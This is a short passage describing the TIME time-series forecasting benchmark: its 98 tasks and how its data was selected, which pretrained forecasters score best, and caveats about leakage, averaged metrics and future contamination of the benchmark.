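*It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduced a benchmark to address the shortage of unused data. The benchmark, TIME, has 98 forecasting tasks on 50 datasets from government portals, companies, universities, open repositories and competitions. The researchers removed series that were nearly constant or statistically indistinguishable from random noise, and used a language model to help choose forecast lengths that suited each application.

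Of the 12 pretrained forecasters tested, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex performed best, and newer versions of a model consistently beat older ones. This suggests that recent progress isn't just better adaptation to the old benchmarks. The only conventional method in the comparison was the seasonal naive forecast, though, so the results don't show whether the pretrained models beat well-fitted conventional ones.

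Qiao and colleagues describe TIME as free from leakage, but its datasets are new mainly in that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used them. A model could still have been pretrained on a public dataset or on related series from the same period, and the benchmark does not hold out whole domains.

A model can also have a good average score but make poor forecasts. In one example, TimesFM-2.5 had a MASE of 0.66 on a series with sharp spikes but missed the spikes. Qiao and colleagues therefore let users inspect the forecasts directly. The ranking of models also changed when they averaged over individual variables instead of whole tasks.

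TIME will become less useful for testing as developers start to train on its data. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on TIME. Google Research does not name TIME among that model's training data, but anyone who tests a later model on TIME will have to check that model's training data too.
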